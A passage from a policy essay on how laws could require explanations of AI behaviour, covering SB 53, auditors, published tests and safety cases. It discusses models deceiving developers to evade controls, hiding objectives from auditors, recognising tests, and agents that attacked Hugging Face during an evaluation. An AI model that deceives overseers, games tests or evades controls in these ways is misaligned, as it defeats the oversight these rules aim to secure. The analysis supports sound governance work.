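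California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must normally report a critical incident within 15 days. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers must report such deception if they discover it, but the law doesn't prescribe how to detect it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and EU rules, also covers some models used only inside the company, because those models might circumvent oversight too.

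New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 has served as a model for federal proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a summary in which OpenAI asks Congress for a similar framework that would override state laws on the same risks. Under this proposal, a federal body would have to evaluate the most capable models but could only recommend changes, not block a release.

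President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the single-page White House accord (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It commits each company to work with an outside auditor but names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The auditor is to assess whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended" (text reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A control that stops an agent from contacting an outside server could pass this audit even if no one knew why the agent tried to contact it.

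### Why a false explanation is hard to punish

A law could go further and require developers to explain their models' behaviour, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that they often relied on coarse notions of explanation, partly because experts don't agree on what makes an explanation valid. Companies therefore have a lot of discretion over the explanations they provide, and may satisfy the wording of a requirement without making their systems easier to oversee.

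Explanation methods often disagree about the same output, so a company that chooses its own method can choose between results. Plausible explanations are also easy to produce with a language model. The National Law Review's *The Explainability Illusion* (2025) gives the example of a letter that attributes a refusal 40% to credit score, 30% to income ratio, 20% to employment history and 10% to other factors. The article names no company that sent such a letter, but the example shows that precise figures prove little, because a reader can't tell whether they describe the model. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

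Larger fines help only if the regulator can distinguish true explanations from false ones. Suppose it imposes a fine F on every explanation it judges false. It catches a share d of the false ones but also wrongly condemns a share a of the true ones. A company that gives a false explanation instead of a true one raises its expected fine by

(d − a) × F

The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. If a regulator catches 50% of false explanations and wrongly condemns 5% of true ones, the expected fine is $450,000 higher for a false explanation than for a true one. That wouldn't deter a company that saves $2 million by skipping the work a faithful explanation requires. A fine of $10 million would, because it raises the difference to $4.5 million. But if the regulator's test is no better than guessing, it condemns true explanations as often as false ones, and the difference is zero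 however large the fine is.

A regulator can check a simple reason for a refusal by rerunning the bank's network. But there is no agreed test for a claim about an agent's objective, and nobody knows what d and a would be for such a claim.

### Five ways to write the requirement

Legislators could respond by making the explanations easier to check, or by asking for something other than an explanation.

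| Requirement | What it would forbid today | Who could check compliance | How it would fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain outputs, with the cost acting as a brake | Every frontier model if regulators read it strictly, almost nothing if they read it loosely | A regulator, but without an agreed test | Developers supply plausible text |
| Use inherently interpretable models for listed uses | Opaque models in those uses, such as refusing loans | Anyone able to read the model | The simple model is less accurate, or one of its inputs comes from an opaque model |
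| Use only explanation methods that pass published tests | Methods that fail, including some that companies now use | Any laboratory with the test and access to the model | Developers optimise for the test |
| Give outside auditors access to internals | Releasing a model that no outside auditor could inspect | A regulator can confirm the access, but not easily the quality of the search | People treat a clean result as proof of safety |
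| Include evidence about internals in a safety case | Training or releasing a model without an adequate argument that it is safe | Independent reviewers with access to the evidence | The developer decides first and writes the argument to fit |

### Explanation as a brake

An explanation requirement might make AI safer by slowing some developers down, even if the explanations weren't very good. One such proposal began as a search for an alternative to pausing AI development. It assumes systems that think in inhuman concepts would be much more expensive to explain than systems people can hope to understand. Developers would then have a reason to avoid building the less understandable systems, which are probably also harder to align.

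Under the proposal, other AI systems that people had vetted carefully would run experiments like the one with the photo of the leather oak, so the proposal doesn't rely on a model's own account of itself. If an earlier question about Christmas trees affected the answer, the developer would have to document this. The developer might then try to make the model less sensitive to context, which would make its behaviour easier to predict.

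The person who made the proposal had serious doubts about it and gave it only a lukewarm endorsement. He expected such a law either to be so broad that it obstructed valuable software or to have loopholes that defeated its purpose. He also foresaw constant disputes about whether an explanation was adequate, and thought strong laws would become politically feasible only after some unexpected alarm.

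The assumption that systems with inhuman concepts cost more to explain also holds only if the regulator rejects false explanations. Otherwise, developers of these systems can supply fluent text as cheaply as anyone else, and the law mainly slows down companies that try to explain their models properly. The political forecast is harder to judge. The attack on Hugging Face was surely an unexpected alarm, but the White House responded with a voluntary accord that requires no explanations.

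A court could impose a cruder constraint by halting development. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. The filing, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that OpenAI admits to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". If that were enough to stop one company, it would be enough to stop every frontier developer. But the order would end once third parties approved the guardrails, even if no one understood the model any better.

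### Readable models for some uses

A duty to use inherently interpretable models is the easiest of the five to enforce, because the regulator can read the model. Rudin's version applies only where a simple model predicts equally well, so it does not restrict current language models. Legislators could drop that condition and ban opaque models from certain decisions, regardless of how much accuracy is lost. Under such a ban, the bank could not use a language model to refuse anyone, but it could still use one to answer customers' questions.

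The requirement would also need to cover inputs. Otherwise, a bank could formally comply by using three readable rules, one of which refuses anyone with a "reliability score" below 40, while an opaque network calculates that score. The court in the SCHUFA case considered a similar division of labour between a lender and a credit agency.

Legislators could also apply this idea to an agent by regulating its permissions. The billing company could put a short list of rules between the agent and the delete command, even though such a list can't replace the agent. One rule could allow the agent to delete an old record only if the new system holds one with the same customer number, opening date and balance. On Wednesday, software would have checked all 300 records against this rule and blocked the deletion of any that had no match.

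The company would then know that the deleted records met its definition of a duplicate, though not whether the agent deleted them for that reason. That may be enough to protect customers' accounts. But the rule prevents only the actions it covers. An agent that couldn't delete a record might overwrite it with blanks, unless someone had anticipated this and written the rule to cover it.

### Published tests for explanation methods

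Regulators could instead allow opaque models but require developers to explain outputs only with methods that have passed a public test. The random-weights test is an obvious candidate, but Guided Backpropagation failed it on one set of images and passed it on another, so the law would also have to specify the test data.

A regulator could apply the hint tests to the text a model writes about its own reasoning, and set a minimum rate at which models must acknowledge the hint. With a minimum of 80%, DeepSeek-R1 would have failed narrowly in Young's study and by far more in Anthropic's, so the law would also have to specify the hints and the judge that reads the text.

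The number of test cases also matters. A model that acknowledges 75% of hints in the long run has about a 15% chance of scoring at least 80% on a test of 100 cases. With 1,000 cases, the chance is well below one in a thousand.

Once a test is public, developers will train for it. A model could learn to mention the type of hint used in the test and still leave out other influences. Regulators could keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, but a model might still recognise that it was being tested. These measures would make the results more informative, but they would not show that an explanation of a particular deletion is true.

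Someone also has to write the tests, and Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as hoping that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Developers know the most about their own models, but they benefit from standards that those models already meet, so a government body or outside researchers would need the power to reject tests that are too easy.

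A less demanding test might be whether people can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, even if the reasoning is incomplete. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI wants developers to make this their first shared check. Researchers can measure it by having a model misbehave in a test and counting how often a monitor notices. According to the summary, OpenAI hasn't proposed a pass mark or settled how a company would show it had passed.

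### Auditors with access to the model

Access is easier to define than a good explanation. A law could list what an auditor must receive, such as activations, unedited chains of thought, earlier versions of the model and details of its training. A regulator could then ask the auditor whether the developer had provided all of it. Such a law could also remove limits like those in OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

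Without a requirement, developers decide how much outsiders see. A November 2026 Business Standard article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies.

Auditors with access to a model can still miss a hidden objective, as happened with the hardest models in AuditBench. An auditor's report should therefore state how often the same search finds objectives that researchers planted in comparable models. Auditors could inflate that figure by testing on easy models, so the regulator should choose the test models and not tell the auditors what was planted in them.

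Auditors also need to be independent. If developers choose and pay them, auditors who raise fewer problems may get more work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal for federal law would require building a new industry of private assessors. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones.

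The institute considers liability for severe harm the hardest part to define, because it would give the other duties consequences but OpenAI states it only as a general principle. One advantage of liability over fines for false explanations is that a court wouldn't always need to know the model's objective. The court would still have to establish that the system caused the harm and that the developer was legally responsible. But liability would usually come too late to prevent the harm, and damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any company can pay.

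### Evidence about internals in a safety case

A safety case puts the burden on the developer to justify using the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. That justification can draw on tests, safeguards and evidence about the model's internals, and doesn't require a complete account of the model. It also covers only "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a safety case for the billing migration wouldn't cover the same agent running a hospital's records.

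Suppose the developer wants to show that the agent will rarely destroy a customer's only account. The agent has completed 3,000 independent tests without doing so, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.1%. At 50,000 tasks a year, it could wrongly delete up to 50 accounts annually. If backups restore 99 accounts out of 100, the company would permanently lose at most one account every two years, on average.

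Then the developer inspects the model's activations and finds that it recognised 90% of the tests, so only the other 300 count. The company could now lose five accounts a year.

| | Before inspection | After inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests that count | 3,000 | 300 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Wrongful deletions per year, at most | 50 | 500 |
| Accounts lost for good per year, at most | 0.5 | 5 |

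Interpretability contributes one fact here, whether the model recognised the tests, and the safety case shows how much depends on it. The developer could respond by building more realistic tests or improving the backups. It would not have to explain the agent's objective, as long as the backups work whatever that objective is. If the agent could also delete backups, the calculation would no longer hold, so reviewers should ask whether it can before they ask about activations.

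The evidence regulators accept would determine how much a duty to produce safety cases forbids. If they required evidence that a model has no hidden objective, no frontier model could pass, since even Neel Nanda sees no foreseeable way to understand a model completely enough to rule out deception. If they accepted evidence of reliable safeguards instead, some limited uses might pass, but that evidence becomes less persuasive as models get better at defeating safeguards.

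Developers can also decide to release a model first and then write a safety case to justify the decision. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Reviewers of an AI safety case need enough access to look for evidence the developer left out and the authority to reject the case.

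### What OpenAI asks for

A model can already do damage during training, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during an evaluation. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for safety cases about this stage. OpenAI believes structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

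Several of the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* would produce evidence that an outside reviewer could check. Under these guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds beyond which training can't continue. They should also hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reassuring text. Transcripts should be stored where nobody can alter them, and a serious alert should automatically pause the training run if the run needs to be stopped before it causes harm. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

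They also include a limited duty to explain. After an incident, the developer should investigate the root cause of the misaligned behaviour and later disclose its findings. The investigation has a specific event to explain, and people can test a proposed cause by changing the training and seeing whether the behaviour comes back. This is more feasible than explaining a model's objectives in general, but it starts only after something has gone wrong.

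Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would be a great improvement but wouldn't be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. That would give investigators more cases to learn from before anyone was harmed. Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run, and he would add board members and technical staff to that group.

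Everyone on OpenAI's list works for OpenAI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company announced that it had introduced safety cases, but an internal process binds a company only as long as its managers want it to. A law could make the same guidelines mandatory by requiring developers to submit each safety case to a regulator before the run and letting the regulator stop the run. OpenAI's proposal for federal law would not give the regulator the power to stop a release.

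### Paying for better methods

Governments could also fund interpretability research instead of requiring its results. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an interpretability research programme led by DARPA. Because funding imposes no requirement, it can't push developers into producing false explanations, and it doesn't write today's methods into law. But developers can go on releasing models while they wait for better methods, and nothing obliges them to use those methods once they exist.

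Public money would be most useful for work that developers have little reason to do well, such as measuring how often their own inspections fail. A public laboratory could train models with planted objectives harder to find than AuditBench's, publish how many each method catches, and keep some models secret for testing auditors. It would need access to frontier models to check whether the results also hold for them, so funding can't entirely replace a legal duty to provide access.

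Legislators could also link the two with a duty that takes effect once methods are good enough. For example, developers might have to search for hidden objectives once a method finds 75% of those planted in the laboratory's secret models and raises false alarms on no more than 5% of models without one. If 10% of models had such an objective, about five in eight of the flagged models would really have one.
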